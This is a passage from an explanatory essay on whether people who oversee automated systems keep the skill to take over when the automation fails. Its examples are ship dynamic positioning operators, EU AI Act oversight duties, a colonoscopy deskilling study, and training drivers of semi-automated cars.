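The five-yearly refreshers prepare seafarers for fires and sinking ships more than for failed automation. An officer with enough time at sea can renew a certificate without showing an examiner that they can navigate after losing the electronic chart. The emergency steering drill is much closer to takeover practice, and crews do it twenty times in the same five years. SOLAS also requires crews to test manual steering after long use of the autopilot and before entering waters that need special caution. The test mainly checks the equipment, but it also gives crews a little practice just before they are likely to need it.

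Taking over is harder for dynamic positioning (DP) operators. If a faulty position signal wrongly shows that the ship has moved, the computer may use the thrusters to drive it off station. The operator has to notice, reject the signal or take manual control, and warn anyone whose work depends on the ship staying still. In September 2012 the diving support vessel *Bibby Topaz* lost DP control in rough weather in the North Sea and drifted, breaking the line that supplied a diver on the seabed with gas and heat. The crew struggled to control the ship manually until they restored the system and could return for the diver, who survived.

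The 150 days of DP work are a recency requirement, and most of those days involve no failure. They need not be evenly spread, so an operator could in principle complete them in the first year and do no DP work for the next four. No known experiment has measured how quickly DP operators or watch officers lose the ability to take over. In the invented example used earlier for choosing an interval, 60 months would be safe only if people lost less than 0.3 percent of their skill a month, which is hard to believe for a rarely used emergency procedure. Employers can add their own simulator sessions, and many offshore clients expect more than the minimum.

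### Overseers of high-risk AI

A person overseeing an AI system may review its recommendations rather than steer a machine. An official might review a recommendation to refuse someone a benefit, or a recruiter might review a ranking of job applicants. Taking over then means rejecting the recommendation and making the decision without it, so the overseer must be able to judge the case unaided.

The EU AI Act treats many such uses as high-risk. Article 14 requires providers to design these systems so that people can understand their limits, notice malfunctions, override a result and stop the system. It also mentions automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a computer's output. Article 26 requires the organisation using the system to assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority". When a system identifies people remotely from their faces or other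 bodily features, two such overseers must normally confirm each match before anyone acts on it.

The Act does not define the necessary competence, require a test of it or name an interval for practice. This is understandable, since no single interval could suit everything the law covers, from exam marking to border control. But an employer could give staff a one-hour course when the system arrives and never check whether they can still do the work without it.

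These duties were due to start in August 2026, but an amendment that came into force that July postponed them, as *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (The National Law Review, 2026) reports. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses that the Act itself lists, such as recruitment and credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products already covered by EU safety law.

Employers could use the delay to try out forms of practice. In airport security, software inserts images of weapons into X-ray pictures of real luggage, then tells the screener whether they spotted the threat. An organisation could likewise put past cases with known errors into an overseer's queue and record how many they catch. This would give overseers unannounced practice during ordinary work and show how much their skills had decayed, without a simulator. The cases would have to be realistic, and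 the software would have to remove them before they affected anyone. Staff could also decide some real cases before seeing the AI's recommendation.

### Colonoscopists with the AI switched off

Some evidence suggests that experts can get worse at unaided work within months of receiving AI help. During a colonoscopy, a doctor looks for adenomas, growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer, and AI can mark suspicious areas on the screen. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues studied four Polish centres that introduced such a system in late 2021 as part of a trial (*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, 2025). Afterwards, doctors did some examinations with the AI and some without.

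The study, published in *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology*, compared colonoscopies performed without AI in the three months before the AI was introduced and the three months after. The doctors found at least one adenoma in 226 of 795 patients before (28.4 percent) and in 145 of 648 after (22.4 percent). The fall of 6 percentage points (95 percent confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5) remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex. Each of the 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

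The study was observational, and other things may have changed when the centres introduced AI. It had no comparable centres working without AI over the same months, so it cannot rule out that a change in referrals left fewer adenomas to find. The centres were also busier, with 1,382 examinations in the later period (734 of them with AI) compared with 795 in the earlier one, and hurried or tired doctors may miss more.

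Doctors found adenomas in 25.3 percent of the AI-assisted examinations, a lower rate than they had achieved unaided before AI was introduced, although AI increases detection in most randomised trials. Either the doctors had become so much less attentive that the AI could not make up for it, or the later patients had fewer adenomas. The study cannot distinguish between these explanations, which is another reason for caution.

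Even if the AI caused the whole fall, the doctors may not have lost any skill. Three months is a short time for someone who has done thousands of examinations to forget what an adenoma looks like. They may have searched less carefully because they had got used to the AI pointing things out. Lost skill would call for practice, while a lapse in attention might need only a reminder or feedback on each doctor's detection rate. A better study would randomly assign some centres to receive the AI later and follow the same doctors for a year or more, with occasional periods without the AI.

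### Professionals can be called back, but the public cannot

A hospital that suspects its doctors are losing skill can schedule sessions without AI and compare their results. It knows who the doctors are, pays for their time and can stop them from working unaided until they improve. Airlines, shipping companies and robotaxi operators have the same power, whether or not the law sets how often they must use it.

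Nobody has this power over private drivers. About 40 million people in Britain hold a driving licence. Giving each of them one hour of simulator training a year would take 20,000 simulators, each running for 2,000 hours a year. In the RAC Foundation's *More not less driver training needed for semi-automated cars* (2020), its director, Steve Gooding, doubted that manuals would fill the training gap, asking when anyone had last met a person who had read one. New drivers could learn about automation for their driving test, but that would not reach people who passed the test decades ago, or those who borrow or rent an unfamiliar car.

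Cars could deliver the training themselves. A manufacturer could keep the automation locked until the driver completed a short interactive course like the one Roberts and Ebadi tested, and lock it again if the driver had not used it for several months. The car already records how quickly its driver responds to each transition demand. It could also offer a practice takeover on a quiet, straight road, as an airline might encourage hand flying in good weather, and give feedback afterwards. Drivers would probably resent frequent interruptions, and carmakers have little commercial reason to impose them, so a regulator might have to require the training.

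Practice on the road would still cover only the easy takeovers. Every motorway journey in a level 3 car may end with a planned handover at the exit, so drivers could practise that dozens of times a year. But they might go years without having to take over because of a blocked lane or a failed sensor, and no manufacturer can safely stage such an event in traffic.

### Training people or removing the takeover

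Because the public is so hard to train, there is a strong case for building cars that never need their driver in an emergency. *Post-Takeover Proficiency in Conditionally Automated Driving* cites two studies that found drivers could hardly regain stable control in some situations. Both recommended that the car then stop by itself, without first issuing a takeover request. *Take-Over Intention during Conditionally Automated Driving in China* recommends both training drivers and having the car stop automatically in a safe place if they do not respond in time.

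Training drivers and making takeovers rarer can both reduce failures, as an invented example shows. Suppose that a car needs its driver's help once in 10,000 trips, and that untrained drivers handle 80 percent of these takeovers safely. In a million trips there will be 100 takeovers and 20 failures. Training that raises the success rate to 95 percent cuts the failures to 5. If engineers instead make the car need help only once in 100,000 trips, there will be 10 takeovers. Drivers may be rustier and handle only 70 percent of them safely, which would mean 3 failures. The total number of failures can therefore fall even though, as Bainbridge argued, rarer takeovers make people worse at each one.

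The calculation assumes that the car handles the other 90 cases safely by itself, but an automatic response can go wrong too. In San Francisco in October 2023, a driverless Cruise car hit a pedestrian whom another vehicle had thrown into its path. It stopped, then dragged her about 20 feet while trying to pull over. The software had misclassified the collision and carried out a manoeuvre meant to be safe, whereas a human driver who knew that someone was under the car would have stayed put.

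Removing the driver can also leave the takeover duty to a few remote staff. During a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, many Waymo cars sent remote assistants requests for confirmation at junctions where the traffic lights had failed. The company said the surge of requests caused delays, and some cars blocked the road while they waited. A company can train a few hundred assistants far more easily than a country can train millions of drivers, and it can rehearse surges as well as single requests. But it also has to employ enough assistants to handle a surge, or design the cars to handle such junctions without an answer.

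How far designers can reduce the need for human takeover depends on whether the machine can reach a safe state without help. A car can usually stop, although stopping in a tunnel or a fast lane is dangerous. A benefits system can leave a payment unchanged until a person has looked at the case. A colonoscopy can continue without AI, but its quality then depends on what the doctor can see unaided. A DP vessel with a diver on the seabed cannot simply shut down its thrusters. Duplicate computers, generators and position sensors make a takeover rarer, but operators still need to practise for when the duplicates fail together.
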